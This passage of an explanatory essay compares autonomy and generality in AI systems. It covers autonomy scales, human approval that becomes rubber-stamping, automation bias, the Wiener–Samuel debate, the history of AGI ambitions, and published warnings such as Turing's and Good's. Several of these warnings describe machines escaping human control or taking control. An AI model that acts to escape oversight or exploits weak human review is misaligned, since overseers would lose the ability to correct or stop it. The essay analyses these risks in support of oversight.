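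- L5, observer: the agent does the whole job. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch.

Since the same agent can work at all five levels, Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts their levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

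The final decision does not pass to the agent at any single level. At L4, the agent chooses which dataset to download, but the user decides whether to approve its request to log in somewhere. The off-switch at L5 lets the user stop everything at once, but it helps only a user who follows the log closely enough to know when to press it.

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a tester gives it more help in each new round, and the least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. An agent may get a low level because its designers told it to wait for approval or because it could not complete the tasks without help. The test does not distinguish between these cases, although the scale was meant to separate design from ability. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining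 AI Agents*, treat autonomy as an ability and define it as a capacity to operate without outside guidance.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses one scale for what an AI agent can do and another for what it is allowed to do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues, who work for ExxonMobil, compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval. The capability scale runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. The permission scale runs from A1, where the agent acts only when a person invokes it, to A5, where it acts freely within policies people set in advance. Capability sets an upper limit on permission, and the company chooses a level within that limit based on how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and who would answer for it.

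On this scale, the final decision passes to the machine between A3 and A4. At A3, a person must approve the agent's actions unless someone can reverse them or contain the damage. At A4, people set the goal and the limits beforehand but don't approve individual steps, even irreversible ones.

ExxonMobil gives two of its systems permission to do less than they can, by one level in each case. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan the whole repair from a general instruction (C4), but it works under supervision (A3) because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data later in the process. The second answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out tasks (C3) but is only allowed to advise (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. These cases illustrate how a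 company can use the two scales, but they are not a test of whether doing so prevents accidents.

The scheme fits simple machines less well. Zheng and colleagues place a system that detects an object and works out whether a collision is likely at or near C1, and their table caps a C1 system's permission at A1. An automatic brake does little more than that, yet it acts without waiting for approval. They say elsewhere that a less capable system may have more freedom within tight limits, which fits the brake better.

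### Autonomy and generality

The automatic brake is both narrow and autonomous. Examples of the other combinations are just as easy to find.

| | A person makes the final decision | The machine can make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A spelling checker | An automatic braking system |
| General-purpose | A chatbot that only answers | A general agent that runs a project |

A spelling checker underlines a word, and the writer decides whether to change it. A braking system does one job, and it is useful because it brakes without waiting for the driver. Cummings notes that cars with radar can brake much more effectively than people. A chatbot can discuss almost anything, but someone else has to act on what it produces. An agent that runs a project might write the software, order the equipment and pay the suppliers, with its employer checking in once a week.

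A small change can move a system from one column to the other. A spelling checker moves to the right column when it starts replacing words as the writer types, without gaining any new skill. A chatbot also moves there when its owner connects it to an email account and lets it send its own replies, although this gives it a new tool as well. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from "agency", the capacity to carry out intended actions. Their example of a system with little agency but a lot of autonomy is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day unsupervised.

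Generality and autonomy may still go together in practice. Morris and colleagues, who proposed the grid of AGI levels, think that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, and few people would hand a project to a system that could not plan it. But even a narrow system may operate without a person in charge.

### Approval without a real chance to refuse

Suppose that hospital software proposes changes to patients' treatment and a doctor has to click to approve each one, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. If the software makes 200 proposals an hour, the doctor has 18 seconds for each, which may not be enough to open the patient's record. Even with plenty of time, the doctor may be unable to judge the proposals because they rest on patterns in data that the doctor has no means of checking. In either case, the doctor could refuse everything, which would amount to switching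 the software off, but cannot pick out the bad proposals. By the definition used here, the software makes the final decision, although the doctor appears to. Agreements to keep weapons under human control face the same difficulty, since an officer in the doctor's position might satisfy their wording without making the final decision.

Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of L4. They point out that an agent that can earn money on its own after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. Users may also not know when to step in, as Lassiter and Bent show by citing a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when a person had to take over from an agent. ExxonMobil's adviser on wells depends on engineers to catch its flawed recommendations, yet Zheng and colleagues say that there is no external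 record against which to verify its output. The safeguard therefore depends on the expertise of whichever engineer reads the recommendation.

People can approve bad proposals even when they have the information they need. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task. Some had only the instruments, while others also had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do. The instruments were always right, and the aid was right most of the time. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it in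 about 65% of cases, although the instruments contradicted it.

The participants were students and nobody's life was at stake, so the exact percentages may not apply to airline pilots. Unlike the hospital doctor, the students could see the correct readings and were free to act on them, so they did make the final decision, and often made it badly. A real chance to refuse is therefore necessary for human control but does not guarantee that anyone will use it. An employer could test a reviewer by adding known errors to the proposals and counting how many the reviewer stops, which would have been about one in three for these students.

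Long shifts make the problem worse. Cummings reports that people find it very difficult to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and a person supervising a reliable machine may wait much longer than that for its first mistake.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

The problem of machines that act too fast for their supervisors is older than any of these scales. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in. Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His main example was an IBM program that played checkers. It reviewed its past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to different features of the board, and after 10 to 20 hours it could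 beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener accepted that people might in principle come to understand anything a machine did, but he worried that they might understand it only after the machine had finished. Stopping a machine takes information as well as a switch. He compared an operator without that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about his body's position.

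Wiener also thought machines would be dangerously literal. If the owner of a bottle factory programs a machine for maximum production, it may fill the warehouse with unsaleable bottles and bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped it. A machine that learned military strategy from war games might choose a strategy that wins on points but destroys its own nation. Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt must first make sure its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) reads this passage as an early description of what AI researchers now call the value alignment problem, the difficulty of matching a machine's goals to human values that nobody can fully write down.

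None of these machines has general intelligence. Wiener expected the danger to grow as machines became more intelligent, but he needed only a checkers program and a bottle factory to explain the danger of machines that act quickly and follow instructions literally.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". Apart from the occasional malfunction, he argued, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by the programmer's rules.

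Samuel was right that his program had no will, but the bottle factory can bankrupt its owner without one. It does what he specified, and the specification left out sales. The overflowing warehouse is a good example of a subsidiary intention, and knowing that it derives from his own instructions does not help the owner find out about it in time. Similarly, even if nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in, people may not be able to predict what comes out. Samuel had supplied the rules by which his program learned, so in one sense he had put in every move it made, but he could not foresee those moves well enough to win.

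The reply has more force against other things Wiener wrote. In a 1949 passage quoted by Vice, he called every degree of independence given to a machine "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". His 1960 article likewise compares an intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up dominating his Roman master. A slave already has wishes of his own, but Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any.

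Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. In comments on Wiener's work that he drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and objected to blaming the computer for human failings. He preferred Wiener's view from the early 1950s that machines were dangerous because they embodied "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because they had any independent will.

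Samuel and Wiener largely agreed that humans would be at fault for a disaster. But Samuel thought this was a reason to stop worrying about the machine, whereas Wiener expected the machine to carry out a human error faster than anyone could correct it. Samuel even said computers were a million times faster than the brain, which Wiener could have used to support his own argument. Samuel's better argument was that computers had done a great deal of good by 1981 and that Wiener's fears had mostly not come true. This is evidence about how often such disasters happen, which Wiener had not tried to estimate, but it does not show that a fast machine with the wrong instructions is safe. Wiener's warning applied only to machines that nobody can interrupt, and a designer can often avoid the danger by making the machine slower or having it wait for approval.

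### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, noticed early on that human reviewers could trust a machine too much. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes him as saying that important decisions increasingly depended on computer output, and that the "ultimately responsible human interpreter" had to keep judging whether to believe it, much like a person chatting with ELIZA. He later gave a different reason for keeping people in charge, one that does not depend on the machine being wrong or too fast.

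Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of Weizenbaum's 1976 book of the same name, explains that he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a kind of calculation that people can program a computer to do, while choosing takes judgment, which draws on emotions and other nonmathematical things. He held that computers would always lack compassion and wisdom, and that people should therefore never let them make important decisions. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) notes that he held this view even though he was willing to grant that a computer might one day develop a sense of itself.

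Braking before a wall is deciding in this sense, because everyone agrees on what counts as success. Ruling on a prisoner's parole is closer to choosing, because the board has to weigh the prisoner's remorse against the fears of the victim's family. A board member who signs whatever a risk-scoring program recommends has not chosen anything, even though a person officially made the decision.

The line between a machine's decision and a person's is harder to draw than these examples suggest, because people make choices when they design a machine. An engineer had to set how high the braking system's confidence must be before it stops a car hard with a lorry close behind. That choice affects the safety of strangers, and the engineer may have made it years before the car brakes.

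Weizenbaum's view also has a drawback that Wiener's does not. Wiener would have less reason to worry about a parole program that worked slowly, explained its reasons and left time for an appeal. Weizenbaum would still object to that program, even if it led to fewer crimes and fewer needless years in prison than a human board did. Anyone who shares his objection would have to accept the extra crimes and the extra years in prison in order to leave the choice to people.

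## Whether AI research has aimed at general or autonomous machines

People who say that warnings concern only "strong" AI often add that nobody is trying to build it. That claim is easier to test by looking for the aims of generality and autonomy separately, because different projects pursued them for much of the field's history.

### What insiders say the field was for

Roger Schank, an emeritus professor of computer science at Northwestern University, thought in 2015 that hardly anyone was trying to build humanlike machines. Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, were oversold in the 1980s, and he wrote in Edge's *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* that the disappointment ended serious funding for AI that tries to build "virtual humans". Schank divided the field into people who copy how humans think and those who try to "out compute" them with fast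 statistics. He belonged to the first group and was working on a program that would bring up a helpful story at the right moment, as a friend might, from thousands that experts had told on video. People had to label every story by its meaning before the program could match it to a situation, so he saw no reason to fear it.

In China, the machine-learning researcher Zhou Zhihua gave a similar account. In a 2017 interview, which appears in English as Nanjing University's *Professor Zhi-Hua Zhou, Active Both in Cutting-Edge Research and Science Popularization*, he equated strong AI with AGI and associated it with science-fiction films. He described weak AI as imitating particular human abilities to help people in their daily work. *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* (2017) reports his view that research at the time was mainly on weak AI. In a 2018 essay, he reportedly argued that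 mainstream researchers had never aimed at strong AI and should not do so.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, by contrast, wrote in his 2018 essay *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* that human-level intelligence was the goal that attracted most researchers for the field's first sixty years. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants governments to restrict AGI, also says that AGI has been the goal since the start.

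Schank and Brooks both reassured readers about AI, but they gave opposite accounts of what researchers had been working on. Schank told readers not to worry because very few people were building humanlike machines. Brooks told them not to expect superintelligence soon because thousands of people had been working towards human-level AI for 62 years and were still far from it. If Brooks is right about the history, critics of the warnings can't cite a lack of effort. They can still cite the lack of progress, but progress can speed up.

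The two sides were also describing different things. Brooks was writing about what researchers hoped to build, and he accepted that their results were often narrow, while Zhou was writing about the work they did. Someone may join the field hoping to build a mind and then spend a career on face recognition. Schank's "virtual humans" are the product of one method, copying people. A system can be general without copying anybody, and the language models behind today's chatbots came from the statistical side of the division he drew.

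In *Design Lessons From AI's Two Grand Goals* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, distinguishes two goals of AI research. The emulation goal is to understand human abilities and build machines that match or exceed them, and the application goal is to make useful products. He associates emulation with autonomous systems and humanoid robots, and applications with tools that people control. The projects of the past seventy years do not all fit this division. Engineers have built self-driving vehicles for practical purposes, and the most famous medical program of the 1970s imitated specialists but left every decision to a doctor.

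### The early ambition

The documents from the field's first years support Brooks. In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop for ten researchers at Dartmouth College. Their proposal, which gave artificial intelligence its name, rested on the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The topics included getting computers to use human language, form concepts, improve themselves and think creatively. Brooks points out that the world had only a handful of digital computers at the time.

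Much later, in a panel discussion recorded in *Inspired, but not mimicking* (Zhao, 2022), the computer scientist Huimin Lin argued that the conjecture is false because nobody can describe human creativity that precisely. But researchers can sincerely pursue a goal that rests on a mistake, so Lin's objection does not affect the evidence about what they wanted.

Alan Turing had already shown how a general aim could lead to narrow work. In a 1948 report, he considered building a machine that would imitate a whole person, but concluded that the sensors and motors of the day might not be good enough. He suggested that researchers begin with games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent translation and mathematics, because these suited a computer without eyes or hands. Researchers later made a similar compromise with "blocks world", a simulated setting in which programs reasoned about wooden blocks.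 Brooks says that their ambitions went beyond blocks, and that they thought they could make progress there on problems that would matter for human-level intelligence.

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw made the most literal attempt at generality with their General Problem Solver, which they began in 1957. They kept the method of solving problems separate from the facts about any particular problem. A person supplied the starting situation, the goal, the permitted moves, and a table of which moves reduce which kinds of difference. The program then went through a cycle:

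1. It compared the present situation with the goal and picked out a difference.
2. It looked up a move that would reduce this difference.
3. It made the move if it could. If something stood in the way, it set itself the new goal of removing the obstacle and went back to the first step.

Someone hanging a picture reasons in much the same way. The picture needs a nail in the wall, the nail needs a hammer, and the hammer is in a locked shed, so the first job is to find the key.

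The General Problem Solver proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles such as ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Its method was general, but a person had to put each problem into a suitable form, and on realistic problems the number of possible moves grew too quickly for it to search. It also had almost no autonomy. It could set its own subgoals, but it only manipulated symbols in a computer, and a person decided whether to act on the solution.

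Shakey, a robot built at the research institute SRI between 1966 and 1972, made limited progress towards both generality and autonomy. An operator typed in a goal, such as pushing a block into another room, and the robot planned the steps and carried them out by itself, but it was slow and worked only in a few specially prepared rooms. Its builders were trying to combine reasoning, vision and action in one machine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that mainstream AI research never aimed at anything general.

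### Expert systems as advisers

During the 1970s many researchers gave up generality to build more useful programs. They found that a program with extensive knowledge of one subject could solve problems that a general method with little knowledge of any subject could not.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford, recommended antibiotics for patients with serious infections. It contained several hundred rules of the form "if the patient has these signs and the laboratory found this, then there is some evidence for that organism". The program asked a doctor questions, worked backwards from possible diagnoses to the facts it needed, and proposed a treatment. The doctor could ask the reason for a question or how the program had reached a conclusion, and could ignore its advice. On the ten-level scale of automation, MYCIN was at about level 4, where the computer suggests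 an option and nothing happens unless the person acts.

In a blind trial in 1979, specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions for ten patients with meningitis at least as highly as those of Stanford's experts in infectious disease, but hospitals never adopted the program for routine care. MYCIN is a good example of what Zhou meant by weak AI, since it was competent at one task and a person made the final decision.

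Expert systems became a business in the 1980s, and then investors and governments lost patience with them. Schank blamed this disappointment for the end of serious funding for humanlike AI. Zhou described something similar in Japan, where the government's Fifth Generation plan ran into difficulties and high expectations turned to doubt, although many of its goals have since been achieved. Both accounts explain why there was less work on general intelligence afterwards, but neither shows that researchers had never wanted it, since funding decisions can change what people work on without changing their goals.

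*Toward the Starting Line* (2017) describes weak AI as the mainstream of its time and places AGI research outside that mainstream. But it attributes the rise of weak AI to researchers "scaling down the ambitions of AGI", which implies that they once had those ambitions.

### Nilsson and the people who left the climb

Nils Nilsson, who directed work on the robot Shakey and later became president of the field's main American society, wrote in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) that AI had lost sight of its purpose. He said the field's main goal had at first been to write programs with people's general ability to solve problems, but the emphasis had shifted to highly specialised "performance programs". He expected it to shift back, and he predicted that programs with general competence would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do.

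This description fits modern AI agents well, though it came about two decades before them. An agent may use a calculator for a sum or a search engine to look something up. Nilsson was still making the case in 2005, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, where he argued that real human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted to get there by building a general system that people could teach as they teach a new employee, and opposed writing a separate program for each job.

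Zhou told his interviewer that AI research "has never been intended to threaten or replace human workers". This may well be true of his own laboratory, which worked on product recommendation and on predicting faults in energy facilities, but it is wrong about the field as a whole. Nilsson, one of the field's most prominent members, proposed defining success in AI as the automation of most paid work.

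However, Nilsson did not think everyone shared his goal. *Routes to the Summit*, his abstract for a talk given about fifty years after the Dartmouth workshop, compared human-level AI to an unconquered mountain. Early successes such as the General Problem Solver and MYCIN led the climbers to predict they would soon reach the top. When the climb got harder, some left, saying it was "nobler and more important" to use their equipment to help people. Others improved their methods so much that they left to apply them in biology, business and defence. Only "the remaining climbers" were refocusing on the summit, and most of them thought they would need a combination of approaches and perhaps another fifty years.

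Nilsson's account is better evidence about the middle of the period than Brooks's or Zhou's. Nilsson shared the goal and had a strong incentive to claim wide support for it, yet he reported that many of his colleagues had abandoned it. Brooks wrote in one place that the goal had attracted most researchers, and in another that all of them were ultimately interested in it. The researchers who moved to biology in the 1990s may have entered AI because they dreamed of a thinking machine, as Brooks says, but by then they were no longer working on one.

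### Machines that drive themselves

Nilsson counted a driverless Volkswagen's 132-mile trip through the desert as progress in AI. The car, called Stanley, made the trip in October 2005, winning a race that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had organised to encourage work on autonomous vehicles. In the first race, the year before, no vehicle had covered even eight miles.

The organisers gave each team a route as a list of map coordinates shortly before the start. The car then had to find the edges of the road, avoid obstacles and choose its speed, with nobody on board. Officials could stop it by remote control, but they did not approve its turns. Stanley therefore had a lot of autonomy over its driving but almost no generality, since it could not have driven in city traffic or diagnosed an infection.

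The US military had long wanted autonomous machines. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which began in 1983, paid for an autonomous land vehicle and a "pilot's associate", a system to advise fighter pilots. In 2000, Congress passed a law setting a goal that a third of the army's operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. An unmanned vehicle can have a remote driver, so the goal did not strictly require autonomy, but it gave DARPA a reason to pursue it.

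Researchers have been trying to build autonomous systems for at least the last four decades, and public agencies announced that aim, funded the work and offered prizes for it. Critics who deny this would be mistaken even if nobody had been working on general intelligence. They could accurately say that few people in the 1990s were trying to build a machine that was both general and autonomous.

### From a small community to company policy

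The people who adopted the name "artificial general intelligence" in the 2000s did want general machines, but there were few of them. Brooks counted 47 papers in ten years of their journal and about 20 a year at their annual conference. Most were theoretical, and he found none that described a built system with meaningful intelligence. By comparison, one of at least half a dozen computer vision journals had published 2,080 articles since 1987. Brooks thought journalists had wrongly concluded from the new name that somebody had just begun a serious push for human-level AI.

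Brooks was right about the journal and the conference, but by 2018 they were the wrong places to look for AGI research. A reader replied under his essay that mainstream figures such as Demis Hassabis also used the term AGI for their research, and that OpenAI's website listed its mission as "to build safe AGI". Hassabis had founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, who had helped to popularise the term, and their stated aim was to "solve intelligence". Google bought the company in 2014. Its researchers published in the main machine-learning conferences and in *Nature*, so a count of papers in AGI venues would miss almost all of their work.

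A graduate researcher dismissed AGI projects in Motherboard in 2015 as a fringe. The researcher was right that few people were involved but overlooked who was funding them. OpenAI launched that December. In 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, counted 72 AGI projects worldwide. The count is hard to interpret because it gives a handful of academics the same weight as DeepMind, but it shows that the aim had spread well beyond a few start-ups.

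The 2018 charter of OpenAI, one of the best-known AI companies, made both generality and autonomy part of the company's official goal. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits the company to trying to build such systems directly. Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work is a demanding standard of generality. "Highly autonomous" could refer to what the system is able to do alone or to what people let it do alone, but autonomy is part of the goal on either reading.

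Some definitions of strong AI require much more autonomy than OpenAI's charter does. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI and related ideas, including one that describes strong AI as an entirely autonomous system "in no way controlled or influenced by human operators". A company that hopes to sell its product has little reason to build such a system. Someone who uses this definition can truthfully say that the large laboratories are not pursuing strong AI, but that would not answer a warning about the systems described in OpenAI's charter.

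That paper's title is also evidence that more than a fringe of researchers have treated AGI as their guiding goal. Otherwise, nobody would have needed to ask them in 2025 to stop.

### The argument within China

Zhou was rejecting strong AI in something close to the philosophers' sense, a machine with a mind and a will of its own. In the discussion that Zhao recorded, Zhou said that computer scientists want "intelligent tools that obey and help humans" and see no need for conscious organisms that might disobey people or take their place. He compared his work to the invention of aircraft, which were inspired by birds but do not fly as birds do.

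The comparison between AI and flight counts against the idea that AI tools will stay narrow. Aircraft engineers stopped trying to imitate birds and still built machines that fly higher and farther than birds do. Likewise, AI researchers don't need to be interested in consciousness to build AGI.

Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought in the same discussion that it was good for one system to do several tasks, but that a machine with the whole of human intelligence was "neither possible nor necessary" and should not be a major direction of research. He thought special-purpose programs for different tasks were enough. The psychologist Xiaolan Fu disagreed in part with both men, arguing that machines meant to live and cooperate with people might need self-consciousness and would have to recognise human emotions.

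A survey from the same period suggests that most of Zhou and Tan's colleagues did not share their view. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) report answers from 1,032 people in China, collected between May and July 2021, before chatbots made the subject popular. About 29% were AI scholars or worked in AI research and development. The questionnaire used "strong AI" to cover both AGI and superintelligence, and defined AGI as autonomous AI that can complete every task people can.

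| View of strong AI | All respondents | Respondents with academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| People should develop it | 77% | 79% |
| It would pose a risk to human existence | 68% | 72% |

The respondents with honours were 63 fellows or distinguished scholars of Chinese AI and computing bodies. Many respondents must have held both views, since the percentages add up to well over 100. Zeng and Sun circulated the questionnaire partly through their contacts on the messaging service WeChat, so the sample may not represent Chinese researchers in general. Researchers who say that strong AI should be developed may also not be working on it themselves. Only about 5% of the respondents with honours thought that autonomous AI could reach the human level by 2030, and researchers who expect a long wait may favour the goal but work on something else.

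The Chinese government also showed interest in more than narrow tools. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) describes a state-backed plan to achieve breakthroughs in AI by modelling human cognition, the approach that Schank thought had lost its funding. By 2024, local governments in China's three biggest AI centres had issued policies on AGI or large models, mainly to speed up their development, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

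In a January 2025 interview, Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent Chinese AI researcher, took the goal of general-purpose AI for granted and argued about how to reach it. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* summarises his view that China should try several approaches at once, including models of human cognition and methods that learn from little data, rather than simply follow the American focus on language models that need enormous amounts of data and computing power. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) described technology companies and research institutes across the world as racing to develop AGI. That description introduced an interview with Yi Zeng, the first author of the 2021 survey, about why safety should come first.

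### Counting researchers, money and products

Whether the mainstream pursues general AI now depends a good deal on what someone counts.

The sceptics' best evidence is a survey of researchers. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which Nilsson once led, published a panel report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those asked, 77% prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, and 23% preferred the reverse. About three quarters also thought that AGI was unlikely to come from scaling up existing methods.

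The answers about priorities do not show that 77% of researchers reject AGI. A researcher can want both acceptable risks and AGI, and may work on a component of general intelligence while ranking something else higher. Doubt about a method is also little evidence of doubt about the goal, since people who want AGI may be the keenest to find a better method. The 23% who favour pursuing AGI directly are too large a share to be a fringe, so AGI is one of the field's ordinary aims.

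Measured by spending, more AI research has aimed at general intelligence than a count of papers suggests, because a few companies spend far more than everyone else. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 to support its work on AGI. The AGI conference, with about 20 papers a year, was tiny by comparison. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres. Not all of that is spending on AGI, since the same computers also run products for customers. But AGI is OpenAI's stated purpose, and income from those products helps pay for the attempt.

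A count of products in use would have supported Zhou when he gave his interview in 2017. His examples of AI in everyday life were internet search, voice interaction, and systems that control entry to buildings or direct city traffic. Narrow programs like these are still widespread and probably outnumber general-purpose ones, since a single phone may use one to recognise its owner's face, another to sort photographs and another to block unwanted calls. But a count of programs gives a call blocker the same weight as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Measured by the time people spend using it or the variety of work it does, general-purpose AI has a far larger share than it had in 2017.

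Many narrow systems, including spam filters and automatic brakes, have acted without human approval for years, while the first widely used chatbots, though more general, mostly produced text for a person to act on. Companies have since turned the same general models into agents that write and run programs, operate websites and work for hours on a single instruction. These products combine the aims that DARPA and the early AGI community pursued separately.

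AI companies now use such agents in their own work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude writes much of its code. An engineer who reads the code and can reject it still makes the final decision, but a company that gives a general-purpose system so much of its work is pursuing some autonomy as well as generality.

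## What the published warnings say, and how people hear them

Nine well-known warnings about AI published between 1951 and 2026 concern quite different machines. Some of the harms they describe require a machine with general abilities, some require one that acts without approval, and some require neither. AI companies now pursue generality and autonomy together, but not every warning is about systems with both.

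### Machines that outthink people

Alan Turing raised the subject in two BBC radio talks in 1951. In "Can Digital Computers Think?", he reasoned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. He said people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept such machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He expected such machines within a thousand years, if they came at all. In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he imagined machines that never died and sharpened their wits by talking to one another. He thought they would soon surpass people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

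Turing took the idea of machines in control from Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, and scholars disagree about how seriously he meant it. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, dismisses these passages as "comic-strip stuff", while the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads them as gentle mockery with a serious edge. Whether or not he was serious, Turing was describing a machine with general intelligence.

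The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom quotes this condition in a passage from *Superintelligence* that Bookmate reproduces.

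Good's paper, which he did not intend mainly as a warning, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected the word "survival" in that sentence should be "extinction".

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is the most explicit about the kind of AI it concerns. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They define superintelligence as a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and they contrast it with AI tools, which they expect to bring health and prosperity. A critic who says this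 warning is about strong AI, in the sense of very capable general AI, is restating what it already says. But the signatories would reject the claim that nobody is trying to build such a system, because they add that many leading companies say they aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade.

### Weapons, jobs and ordinary failures

In a 2014 article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek sorted the dangers of AI by how soon they might arrive. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can. In the near term, they worried about weapons that choose and kill their own targets, which armed forces were already considering. In the medium term, they expected AI to bring both great wealth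 and great economic dislocation. In the long term, they worried about machines with superhuman intelligence, which might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and invent weapons that people cannot understand.

Two open letters from 2015 rely even less on general AI. In January, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for research to make "increasingly capable" AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what people want. The letter mentions potential pitfalls but no particular catastrophe. An attached paper on research priorities gives examples, from unemployment and legal liability for driverless cars to the long-term problem of controlling a superintelligent machine.

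The July letter calls for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that are beyond meaningful human control. Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet preset criteria and kills them. The signatories thought such weapons were feasible within years, not decades. They feared that an arms race would make the weapons cheap enough to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. Yann LeCun, who had played down fears of superintelligence earlier that year, signed the letter. His positions were consistent, because a quadcopter can recognise a uniform and fire without general intelligence.

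Three later documents are harder to classify. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence about "the risk of extinction from AI". In November 2026, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that also hosts the Statement on AI Risk, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the AI company Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself.

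| Warning | System named | Does the harm need generality? | Does the harm need autonomy? | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | A machine that thinks better than people | Yes | Yes, for taking control | Machines learn from one another and leave people behind |
| Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | Yes | Not stated | Machines design better machines, which may not be docile |
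| Hawking and three others in The Independent, 2014 | Autonomous weapons, AI in the economy, superhuman machines | Only in the case of superhuman machines | Yes, except for economic harm | Killing, economic dislocation, loss of control |
| Letter on research priorities, 2015 | "Increasingly capable" AI | No | No | Systems fail to do what people want |
| Letter on autonomous weapons, 2015 | Weapons that select and attack targets | No | Yes | An arms race puts cheap weapons in the wrong hands |
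| Letter calling for a pause, 2023 | AI more powerful than GPT-4 | For some harms | For some harms | Propaganda, automation of jobs, replacement of people, loss of control |
| Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | "AI" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Superintelligence | For some harms | For some harms | Many routes, from economic obsolescence to extinction |
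| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, 2026 | "Recursively self-improving AI" | Unclear | For escaping control, but not for concentrating power | A company gains too much power, or people lose control of AI |

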